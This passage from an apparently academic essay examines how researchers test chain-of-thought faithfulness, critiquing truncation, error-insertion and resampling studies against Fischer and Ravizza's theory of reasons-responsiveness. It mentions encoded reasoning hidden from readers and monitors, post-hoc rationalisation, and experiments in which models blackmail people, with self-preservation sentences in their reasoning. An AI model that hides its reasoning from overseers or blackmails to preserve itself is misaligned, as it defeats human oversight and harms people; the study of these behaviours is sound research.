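| Change a premise | The question has 20%, and the model reasons from the start | Yes | 6% | The model missed the change or did not act on it |

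Only the last edit gives the model a good reason to change its answer. The original options did not include 6%, so a researcher who changes the premise must also change the options. Receptivity requires a regular pattern, so one correct switch would be weak evidence of it. For example, the answer should be 3% if the premise is changed so that 10% of owners have four sets, and 15% if it is changed to 50%.

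A false step gives the model no good reason to change its answer if the model can tell it is false. The inserted 20% is an easy case because the question contains the correct figure. If the inserted step instead gave a false date that the model couldn't check against the question, or the wrong result of a calculation too long to repeat, it might be sensible for the model to rely on it, just as people rely on their own notes. Fischer and Ravizza excuse someone who unknowingly serves a poisoned drink, and a model that adopts an error it had no way to detect has a similar excuse.

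Rewording the reasoning should make no difference as long as the meaning is preserved. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* treats a difference as a sign of encoded reasoning, in which the words carry information beyond their ordinary meaning. But a researcher has to check that the rewording preserved the meaning before drawing that conclusion.

Cutting the reasoning short leaves all the facts in place but removes some of the deliberation. If the model then gets the question wrong, it probably needed the missing steps, as a person might need to finish a sum on paper. But a model that has to answer halfway through its reasoning is arguably using a different mechanism, so we can learn little from its mistakes about how the full process responds to reasons.

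### Why a changed answer is not enough

If a model reads the inserted 20% and answers 6%, this shows that its answer depends on the text of its reasoning. It doesn't show that the model responds to reasons, because the edit changed nothing about the Huhulians' televisions.

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what causes an answer from what justifies it. When someone adds 204 and 597 on paper, each line both causes the next and justifies it. The inserted 20% causes the model to write 6% but doesn't justify 6% as an answer to the question. Conversely, post-hoc reasoning can justify an answer it did not cause.

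Some studies measure only the causal part. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) adds small random amounts to the numbers in a step, makes the model answer early, and checks whether the answer still matches the one it gave with its reasoning intact. The paper calls a step "true thinking" if it has a real causal effect on the answer and "decorative" if its effect is minimal. This is a reasonable measure of text dependence. But if a model ignores the altered number because it contradicts the question, the step will tend to look decorative, even though the model handled it well.

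In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) goes further and counts an unchanged answer as a violation of faithfulness. For a question about global warming, Khanzadeh replaced the first step of GPT-4o's reasoning with a denial that humans cause it. The model still gave almost the same final answer, which counted as a violation. Khanzadeh reports that the model often identified the contradiction in later steps and returned to its original view. The paper calls this good for accuracy but "catastrophic" for faithfulness.

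This is backwards as a test of whether a model responds to reasons, because a good reasoner would reject an unsupported denial in its reasoning, which is not evidence about the climate. Khanzadeh has a point about a model that writes as though the denial were true and then contradicts it in its answer, because its reasoning would mislead a reader. But the score doesn't distinguish this model from one that openly corrects the error. The evidence is also thin, since Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but bases the overall violation rate of 77% on 30 chains of thought.

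Jia and Mu make a subtler version of the same mistake when they write that if the model recovers the correct answer after an edit, the written chain did not causally determine the output. This doesn't follow if the model wrote a correction. A sentence such as "the problem says 24%, not 20%" is also part of the written chain, and it may be why the model got back to 7.2%. We can conclude only that the altered step did not determine the answer.

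Lanham and colleagues designed each of their tests to rule out one kind of failure, and they didn't present any single test as conclusive evidence that reasoning is faithful.

### Is the edited model running the same process?

Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires holding the mechanism fixed. An editing experiment does this only if the model uses the same process to continue from text it didn't write as it does to continue from its own.

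Editing a model's chain of thought might change the process that produces its answer, even though the edit leaves the weights alone. One argument that the process stays the same is that the weights are the same and nothing marks the edited sentence as foreign. But the same weights also produce everything else the model does, from translating a poem to writing code, so a useful description of the process has to be narrower than "whatever the weights compute".

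In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) insert flawed reasoning into a model's chain of thought to measure its faithfulness. They ran their main tests on twelve publicly available models because closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, often have safeguards such as signature verification that make it difficult to edit the reasoning directly. For two closed models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they instead presented flawed reasoning on maths problems as the model's earlier message and then, as the user, asked it to continue.

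GPT-5.1 often described the inserted reasoning as the user's and criticised it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly continued from it. GPT-5.1 scored 13% for faithfulness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87%, but Han and colleagues warn that these results should be treated with caution and leave both models out of their main comparison. They acknowledge that GPT-5.1 was right about the error. It scored badly because the test depends on the model treating the inserted text as its own reasoning, but GPT-5.1 took it to be someone else's, so we can learn little from its score about how it would treat its own mistakes.

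Outside researchers therefore have to do most of this work on models with public weights, and can't assume that the results hold for the most capable closed ones. They can still test a closed model by changing a premise in the question, because that requires no access to the reasoning.

Inserting text directly into a model's reasoning avoids the confusion about who wrote it, but Kang and colleagues found that even a direct edit can change how the model works. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published, sums of two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the standard chain of thought goes:

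111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

The researchers generated 256 chains in this format and changed one number in each, for example turning the second 511 into 611. They checked whether the model next wrote 641, which follows from the edit, or 541, the original figure. At this second addition, the model followed the edit 21.1% of the time.

The researchers suspected that the model was detecting the error and getting its information from elsewhere. To test this, they recorded its attention patterns (how much weight it gave each earlier token) while it solved 20 other, unedited sums. When they forced the model to use these patterns on the edited sums, it followed the edit 73.3% of the time. As a control, they forced it to use patterns recorded from *edited* versions of the 20 sums, and it followed the edit only 14.7% of the time, so the increase to 73.3% can't be a side effect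 of imposing recorded patterns in general.

Another experiment supports this explanation. A transformer processes each token through a sequence of layers, and the researchers changed the number at different layers. The model mostly followed changes made in layers 5 to 19 but kept to the original number when the change was made earlier or later. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check for inconsistencies, so the model can still adjust for an early change, while a very late change comes after the model has settled on an answer.

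The edit seems to trigger a different process from the one it was supposed to test, just as the sign brings in the Devil in the story about Jones. The 21.1% may mainly measure what the model does when something looks wrong, rather than how it normally adds.

The comparison with the Devil is limited because his manipulation replaces Jones's deliberation, whereas checking a suspicious number is a normal part of deliberating. Someone who rereads a question after noticing an odd figure hasn't switched to a different mechanism. If the mechanism includes this checking, forcing the model to use its ordinary attention patterns disables part of what we wanted to test, so 21.1% is the better figure. If it includes only addition when nothing looks wrong, 73.3% is better.

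Fischer and Ravizza don't have a theory of mechanisms that would settle whether a model's mechanism includes its checking. Including it seems more natural, because we would describe a careful person that way. But anyone who includes it has to do so consistently, and can't excuse a model that misses an error by saying that a different mechanism must have been operating.

Kang and colleagues' evidence is also narrow. It comes from one model doing three-digit addition, and the effect was weaker at most of the other steps where they saw it. It shows that an edit can alter the process, but not how often this happens on harder problems.

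### Handwritten and resampled edits

If an edit looks wrong to the model, researchers could try one that looks right. Macar and colleagues compared both kinds of edit in fictional scenarios where a model can blackmail someone or expose private information as a whistleblower. These scenarios are also closer than algebra to Fischer and Ravizza's subject, because the model chooses what to do.

The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some of these themselves and took others from other models or from the same model in a different context. They compared the inserted sentences with on-policy sentences of the same kinds, resampled from the model at the same point.

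The handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on how often the model blackmailed or exposed anyone. The resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. This suggests that a researcher who tries only a handwritten sentence might wrongly conclude that doubt makes no difference to the model's decision.

The difference was much smaller in the text right around the edit. In the blackmail scenario, the model's plan shifted after 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of resampled ones. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect in 24.5% of cases, and resampled ones in 11.4%. Macar and colleagues observe that models often ignore foreign sentences or quickly overwrite them, which would explain how a sentence could briefly change the plan but not the final decision.

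The same words in the same place give the same probabilities for what comes next, whether or not the model wrote them. Any advantage of a resampled sentence must therefore come from what it says and how well it fits the context. The resampled sentences may also have contained more than the intended doubt, such as the start of a different plan, and this extra content could explain part of their larger effect.

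Resampling is also hard to use for inserting a specific error, because the model might produce that error only once in many thousands of attempts, or never. Researchers could instead study the mistakes a model makes naturally, but these would mostly occur on questions it finds difficult.

Jia and Mu defend artificial edits on different grounds. They describe their edits as non-naturalistic by design, and compare them to situations in which a model receives a wrong step from an outside source, such as a faulty tool, a retrieved document or another AI system. They also found that when a model reached a wrong answer after an edit, its continuation reused more of the inserted words than when it ignored the edit. This is some evidence that the model used the inserted content and was not just confused by it.

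Their defence is convincing if we want to know how easily bad information can mislead a model, but less so if we want to know how the model uses its own reasoning, which Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires us to know.

### When a second route gives the same answer

If two people push a car and either could move it alone, the car keeps moving when one of them stops. This doesn't show that the person who stopped wasn't pushing before. Philosophers call an outcome with more than one sufficient cause overdetermined.

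A model's answer can be overdetermined in the same way. The model might work out 7.2% in its written reasoning while also computing it internally from the question. If researchers delete the written multiplication, the internal computation can still supply the answer. The model may also have a backup that operates only when the usual route is disrupted. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers disabled one component of a model and others compensated for it.

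Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, tried to make a model's reasoning more faithful by penalising unfaithful reasoning. They found that its answers were still often causally independent of what it had written, even when the reasoning was long and detailed. If editing the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model did not need the original text to reach that answer. The original text may still have contributed to the answer in the unedited run.

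The second route can also run through the text. In another of Kang and colleagues' tests, the model only had to copy the final sum from the step before, where the researchers had changed it. It copied the altered sum about half the time and gave the original otherwise. The researchers conclude that when it gave the original, the model had already determined the answer independently of its chain of thought. But the chain still contained "541 + 5", so the model could have added those numbers again. The result shows only that the model didn't rely on the altered figure in those cases.

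After an idea is deleted, the model may write it again. Macar and colleagues measure this by counting how many times they have to resample before the idea stays out of the rest of the reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. When the researchers removed each sentence only once, all types of sentence looked roughly equally important, but in runs where the idea never returned, sentences that formed a plan had larger effects than the others. An experiment that deletes a sentence once may therefore underestimate how much its content matters.

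Inserting an error is supposed to solve the problem of overdetermination by making the two routes disagree. The answer then shows which route prevailed in the edited run, but Kang and colleagues' results suggest that the disagreement can make the model rely less on the text. If so, an answer of 7.2% is poor evidence about which route the model would have used without the edit.

Overdetermination doesn't count against responsiveness to reasons. A person who can do a sum both on paper and in their head is no less responsive than someone who can do it only on paper, as long as both methods would give a different result if the numbers changed. A memorised 7.2% fails this condition because it would stay the same if the question changed to 20%. If a model's answers follow the premises across many such changes, some process in the model is responding to them, but the written reasoning may not be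 part of that process.

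## Cutting the reasoning short and removing single steps

Researchers can test whether the written reasoning contributes to the answer by stopping the chain partway or by removing or altering a single step. These edits leave the question unchanged, so they measure whether the answer depends on the text rather than whether the model responds to reasons.

### Early answering

Most later work builds on an experiment that Lanham and colleagues ran in 2023 on eight collections of multiple-choice questions. They cut each of the model's chains of thought after every sentence, so a four-sentence chain gave five versions, from an empty one to the complete original. They then asked the model to answer from each version. Researchers call this test early answering.

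For each cut, they counted how often the model gave the same answer as with the complete chain. If the model gives that answer after one sentence, it probably settled on its conclusion before writing the rest.

They summarised the counts in a score called the area over the curve (AOC). Imagine a graph with the share of the chain that the model receives along the bottom and the share of matching answers up the side. The score is the area between the curve and the line at 100%:

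AOC = Σ_L w_L ∫₀¹ (1 − m_L(x)) dx

Here m_L(x) is the share of matching answers when chains of L sentences stop after a fraction x of their length, and w_L is the fraction of all chains that have L sentences. A score near zero means the model would have given its final answer almost from the start.

Suppose, for example, that the answers from four-sentence chains match the full-chain answer 40% of the time with no sentences kept, then 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time with one, two, three and four sentences kept. The gaps to the 100% line are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Straight lines between the points make four trapezoids, each a quarter of the graph wide, with a total area of 0.25 × (0.55 + 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.35. If three-quarters of the task's chains have four sentences, and the rest have three sentences and an area of 0.15, the task's score is the weighted average, 0.75 × 0.35 +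 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.30.

The score combines how often the reasoning changes the answer with how late it does so. Suppose a model guesses among five options when it has no reasoning, and the first of four sentences then determines its answer. The matching share rises from 20% to 100% after one sentence, and the area is only 0.10, even though the reasoning changed the answer 80% of the time. The score can therefore be low when the reasoning often changes the answer but does so early.

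Lanham and colleagues' results varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Kind of question | AOC | Accuracy without reasoning | Change in accuracy with reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA | Logic, from a Chinese civil service exam | 0.26 | 42% | +1.0 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68% | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 71% | −4.7 |
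| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.11 | 59% | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 82% | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder grade-school science | 0.05 | 88% | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy | Grade-school science | 0.02 | 96% | +0.8 |

The complete chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three science datasets. A second test, which inserted mistakes into the chain, ranked the tasks in almost the same order.

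The scores are largely unrelated to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest score, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only one point, so the reasoning must have changed nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy.

The scores follow the model's accuracy without reasoning much more closely, with TruthfulQA as the main exception. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relies on its reasoning more when it can't do the task without it. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time without reasoning, so reasoning could correct very few answers.

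### Filler tokens and separate contexts

Reasoning might also help regardless of what it says, because every extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the chain of thought with strings of dots, ranging from no dots to the length of the longest chain they had sampled for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any task, and it fell slightly on some.

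This result does not hold for newer models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) had warned that such failures might not carry over to larger scales. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5, when made to answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately, got 45% right without filler and 51% with it. The filler was text such as a count up from one, and repeating the problem many times had a similar effect. The gain is modest, but it shows that recent models can do some useful computation that doesn't appear in their text. Replacing a reasoning step with neutral text of the same length may therefore preserve part of the step's benefit.

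*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests a way to make answers depend more on the written steps. In "factored decomposition", a model splits a question into subquestions and answers each in a separate context without seeing the original question, though it does see that question when it combines the subanswers. Sensitivity to truncation, calculated as an area like the one above but on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 10.8 with an ordinary chain of thought to 20.5 with factored decomposition, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.8%.

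### Model size

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by measuring how often each model's answer with no reasoning differed from its answer with complete reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six of those, it did so more often than any other model, including the smaller ones, which gained little or no accuracy from reasoning. A model seems to depend on its reasoning most when it is capable enough to benefit from it but still needs it to do the task.

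They found a similar pattern on sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, where they could control the difficulty directly. The larger the model and the easier the sum, the more often it gave the same answer with and without reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the size comparison on two families of public models, Llama 2 and Pythia. The paper's normalised version of the score correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74, meaning a linear fit accounts for 74% of the variation), but the raw score showed almost no correlation (R² = 0.025). If the normalised version is the better measure, much of what looks like unfaithfulness in capable models may be their ability to answer the question without written reasoning.

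In reasoning models, the effect of size depends on what researchers measure. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations partway through its reasoning. They compared the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with four distilled models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MMLU questions. The probe could identify the answer early for the largest model but started near chance for the smallest. Results for the models from 7 to 32 billion parameters were largely alike. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding, though the distilled models are built on a different base model from DeepSeek-R1, so size isn't the only difference.

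In contrast, *Lie to Me* found almost no relationship between size and faithfulness, as rated by a Claude Sonnet model, across 12 reasoning models (R² = 0.07). Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. This finding is compatible with the previous one, because a model can describe its reasoning honestly even if it could have reached the answer without writing anything.

### Stopping reasoning models early

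*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) cut the chains of reasoning models to the first 75%, 50% or 25% and added a sentence stating that the model had enough information to answer. With 75% of the chain, the models still solved over 90% of the problems they had originally solved. With half, they still solved about three-quarters. The paper concludes that later steps contribute little to correctness, which is fair for the final quarter of a chain but understates the effect of removing half.

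In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made three Qwen3 reasoning models give an answer before any reasoning and again after each sentence of it. In the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point on only 32% of questions, averaged over several kinds of task. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. When the task was to pick the right software tool, the answer almost never changed. Stopping the model early could save 500 tokens per question with a 2% drop in accuracy.

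The title of Datta and colleagues' paper goes further than their evidence. On multiple-choice questions, they recorded only which option had the highest probability. If the same option stayed on top but rose from 30% to 99%, they would count no change, although the model had moved from a weak guess to near certainty. The answers were also less stable than the headline figure suggests. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed and then returned within a few sentences about three times per chain on average. Datta and colleagues treat these brief flips as noise and smooth them out.

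Whether a model settles on an answer early depends heavily on the question. Boppana and colleagues compared a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall, with GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's larger open-weight model. They made the models answer partway through their reasoning, and used another language model, the monitor, to check whether the chain so far had indicated an answer.

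On MMLU, forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the monitor could detect a conclusion in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, both forced answering and the monitor started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the two methods' rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the hard questions the model became ready to give its final answer at almost the same rate as that answer became apparent in the text. For GPT-OSS the difference was 0.334 on MMLU and 0.185 on GPQA-Diamond. This is a much weaker contrast, and some of the model's reasoning on hard questions may also come after it has settled on an answer.

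### Resampling a sentence

Stopping a chain at its fortieth sentence shows what the model would answer at that point, but not everything that sentence contributes, because the sentence might matter only through what the model writes next. "Let me convert this to decimal first" doesn't help a model that has to answer immediately, but it could determine what the model writes in the next fifty sentences.

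Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared two measures of a sentence's importance. *Forced-answer importance* extends early answering. They made the model answer 100 times just before a sentence and 100 times just after it, and measured how far apart the two distributions of answers were. For *counterfactual importance*, they let the model finish its reasoning instead. They drew 100 continuations that kept the sentence S and 100 that restarted just before it, so that the model wrote some other sentence T in its place. If T meant much the same as S, they left that run out. They then calculated

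importance(S) = D[ p(answer | T in place of S, T unlike S) ‖ p(answer | S) ],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) ).

In an invented example, the model answers 19 in 90% of runs and 20 in the rest when it keeps the sentence, but is equally likely to give either answer when it writes something else in its place. The importance is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. If keeping the sentence only changed the split to 52% and 48%, the importance would be about 0.001. The score doesn't depend on whether the change makes the answer more accurate. A sentence that made the model answer 20 in 90% of runs would also score 0.51, even if the correct answer were 19.

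The researchers applied both measures to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and chose ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain, averaging 144 sentences. Another language model labelled each sentence by function, such as calculating, recalling a fact or planning.

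The two measures gave different rankings. Calculations mattered most under forced answering. Under counterfactual importance, sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty ranked highest, including those where the model went back on an earlier step. Many calculations seem to be necessary but predetermined by the model's choice of method, so if one line of arithmetic is deleted, the model usually writes a similar one.

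One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and doesn't need a leading zero. Between the sixth and twelfth sentences, the model's chance of ending with the correct answer fell steadily. In the thirteenth, it decided to convert the number to decimal, and that chance rose sharply. It found that the number is 419,430, which takes 19 bits, noticed the conflict with 20 and eventually worked out why the first answer was wrong. Forced answering did not show the importance of the thirteenth sentence because the model had not yet done the conversion at that point.

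Counterfactual importance also comes closer to holding the mechanism fixed, because the model writes every replacement sentence itself and finishes its reasoning normally.

The evidence comes from ten maths problems and mainly one model, and the researchers call the work preliminary. They chose problems near the limit of the model's ability, where a single sentence can affect the result most. They also say their analysis doesn't fully handle overdetermined outcomes, so a sentence can look unimportant when another part of the chain would lead to the same result.

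### Decorative steps

The True-Thinking Score in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* tries to deal with such backups. For a reasoning step s, let C be the steps before it and y the answer the model gives after its complete chain. Let s′ and C′ be versions with small random changes to their numbers. The researchers stop the model right after the step and compare its confidence in y:

Necessity = P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)

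Sufficiency = P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)

Score(s) = ½ ( |Necessity| + |Sufficiency| )

The sufficiency term matters when several steps support the same conclusion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a step repeats an earlier result. When the earlier steps are intact, altering the repeated step lowers confidence only from 0.97 to 0.96. When the earlier steps are altered, keeping the repeated step intact raises confidence from 0.15 to 0.45. The score is ½ (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. A test of necessity alone would have measured only the drop of 0.01, making the step look almost useless.

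The paper tests eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, mostly on maths. It calls a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average step score on harder competition problems was around 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Some steps in which the model appeared to check its own work were also decorative.

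To test whether the score identifies the right steps, the researchers deleted steps from the chains of Nemotron3-Super-120B and asked for the answer again. Removing the lowest-scoring half largely preserved accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened chains. The paper reports that this cut the model's reasoning length on MATH by 66%, but its figures show a fall of one-third, from 732 to 488 tokens.

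The estimated proportion of decorative steps is probably too high. The researchers ask for the answer immediately after each step, as in forced-answer importance, so a plan's score leaves out its effect on the steps that follow. This may also help explain why later steps tend to score higher. The researchers also apply the cut-off to each step separately, but in a chain of 150 steps, many tiny effects could add up to a large one.

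Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. This can be compatible with Lanham and colleagues' finding on size, though the two seem to conflict. A small model that repeats itself will have many low-scoring steps even if it relies heavily on its reasoning as a whole.

### Corrupting steps at different depths

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a chain where the text matters most. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and measured how much the model's confidence in the right answer fell. To corrupt a step, they changed "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", for example, or "every wumpus is a zumpus" to "no wumpus is a zumpus".

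They measured confidence as the gap between the model's raw score for the correct answer and its highest raw score for any other token, divided by the typical spread of the model's scores so that they could compare models. Their metric is the percentage fall in this gap:

NLDD = 100 × (gap with clean chain − gap with corrupted chain) / |gap with clean chain|

If a corruption reduces the gap from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If the gap grows from 4 to 6, NLDD is −50, which means the model was more confident with the corrupted reasoning than with the original. The researchers define the reasoning horizon as the position with the highest average NLDD, excluding the first step.

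They tested three instruction-tuned models of 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model, on 100 examples from each of three tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, NLDD was about 96 for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.1 and 61.5 for Gemma 2. On PrOntoQA, which consists of logic puzzles about invented creatures, it was 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder, 20.6 for Llama and −52.5 for Gemma, although all three answered at least 99% of the puzzles correctly. (The paper's main text swaps the first two figures, but both of its tables agree on this order.)

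Ye and colleagues report that influence consistently peaks 70–85% of the way through the chain and then decays, but their table doesn't support this. The peaks come at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K, step 9 or 11 of 12 on a bracket-matching task, and step 11 or 16 of 16 on PrOntoQA, which is a range from 63% to 100%. Only three of the nine peaks fall between 70% and 85%. In two cases the peak is the last step, so no decay can follow it. A late peak is unsurprising in arithmetic, where the last steps usually contain the result.

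The paper acknowledges a further problem. Because the method deletes everything after the corrupted step, a low value could mean either that the model doesn't rely on that step or that the earlier steps were already enough for it to reach its answer.

### What a low score can mean

At least three explanations could account for a low score on any of these tests, and researchers can check for each. They are more specific than the common interpretation that the reasoning is for show.

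An answer may survive cuts to the reasoning because the question is easy for the model. Asking for an answer with no reasoning would show this, as it did on ARC Easy. Khanzadeh reports a similar contrast between subjects, with answers surviving a contradicted first step in 96% of science questions but only 20% of maths questions. Those figures can't be relied on, however, because they don't fit his sample of 30 chains. A rate of 96% needs at least 23 chains, and the 92% he gives for general knowledge needs at least 12 more, for a total of at least 35.

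The model may instead start undecided and settle on an answer partway through, in which case the early steps should matter and the later ones shouldn't. Researchers could detect this by forcing an answer at many points, preferably recording the model's confidence as well as its preferred option. Reasoning after the model has settled may still be a real check, as when someone redoes a sum and gets the same total. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where their probes also detected large shifts in the model's expected answer. Backtracking and realisations therefore seem to accompany real uncertainty about a question, although the shifts didn't consistently occur at the same point in the text as them.

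Finally, the model may be able to reach the answer another way, either from other steps in its reasoning or directly from the question. If it uses other steps, disturbing those too should make the tested step matter, which is what the sufficiency half of the True-Thinking Score measures. If it works directly from the question, even extensive changes to the reasoning may make no difference. Gemma's results on PrOntoQA look like an extreme case, since its confidence in the right answer rose when researchers damaged its reasoning. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma computes the answer in advance and that its reasoning then gets in the way. But their edit also shortened the reasoning, so to know which change made Gemma more confident, they would need to shorten it without adding an error.

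## Inserting errors and seeing whether the answer follows

Cutting a chain of thought short removes some of the model's reasoning but adds nothing false. Inserting an error is a harder test, because the model can follow the error, point it out, or reach an answer without relying on it.

Lanham and colleagues ran an early version of this test, illustrated earlier with the television question, on their eight tasks. They scored it the same way as their truncation test, so a higher score again means the answer depended more on the chain of thought. The score was 0.52 on the algebra problems in AQuA and 0.07 on the school science questions in ARC Easy.

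Scores on all eight tasks were higher than under truncation, but some of the increase comes from the method. Cutting a chain after its last sentence leaves it complete, so the answer can't change, whereas a mistake in the last sentence can change it. The model also wrote a new continuation after each mistake, which adds some random variation.

Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, explicitly state the assumption behind such scores, which is that an error in faithful reasoning should change the model's decision. They compared five ways of prompting Llama 2 70B on common-sense questions. The most accurate method did relatively badly on the inserted-mistake measure, while a method with weak accuracy did well because it made the model more likely to change its answers. The measure therefore gives higher scores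 to models that are easily confused, so we also need to know what the model did with the mistake.

### Three ways to respond to an error

Jia and Mu classified how a model responded to altered reasoning steps. They began with 11,390 questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles that earlier language models did badly on. They kept the 7,691 that Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter Google model, answered correctly in at least three steps. In each chain of thought they altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. They could classify 21,238 of the continuations.

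In one of their illustrations, someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The altered step has her buy 7 more, which makes 12. The model can then respond in three ways:

- **Silent recovery:** it writes that she has 8 apples and never mentions the 7.
- **Explicit correction:** it points out that the problem gives 3, not 7, and reaches 8.
- **Error propagation:** it carries on with 12 and gets the question wrong.

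Jia and Mu call silent recovery "silent bypass", which suggests that the model ignored its written reasoning, but it may instead have noticed the error and not mentioned it. Jia and Mu also counted any wrong final answer as error propagation, whether or not the inserted error had clearly caused it.

They used seven kinds of error. Two change the arithmetic, and they used these only on GSM8K in the main experiment. The other five are errors in words, which they used on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how often Gemma's answer was wrong after each kind of error.

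| Kind of error | What the altered step does | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation swap | Changes an operator, such as + to − | 2.6% | – | – |
| Arithmetic change | Changes a number | 8.6% | – | – |
| Confidence injection | Asserts a wrong answer as certain | – | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| Wrong elimination | Rules out the correct answer | – | 26.4% | 43.4% |
| Reversed logic | Flips a conclusion | – | 24.5% | 43.5% |
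| False analogy | Adds a misleading comparison | – | 20.5% | 41.3% |
| Premise contradiction | Denies a factual claim | – | 8.5% | 32.4% |

### The difficulty gradient

Jia and Mu ran the same experiment on two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The accuracy in the next table is for the unedited questions.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Silent recovery | Explicit correction | Error propagation |
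|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| | MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| | MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| | MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
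| | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

For Gemma, error propagation rose from 3.9% to 22.3% to 40.9% as the questions got harder. Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning goes from "decorative" to "load-bearing" as a task approaches the limit of what the model can do. This fits Lanham and colleagues' earlier suggestion that a model relies more on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it.

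The strongest evidence for the gradient comes from within MMLU, where every question has four options and the researchers used the same five kinds of error throughout. Gemma answered 93% of high-school psychology questions correctly, and an inserted error misled it in 7.5% of continuations. It answered 36% of college mathematics questions correctly, and an error misled it in 52.2% of continuations, though that figure comes from only 90 continuations.

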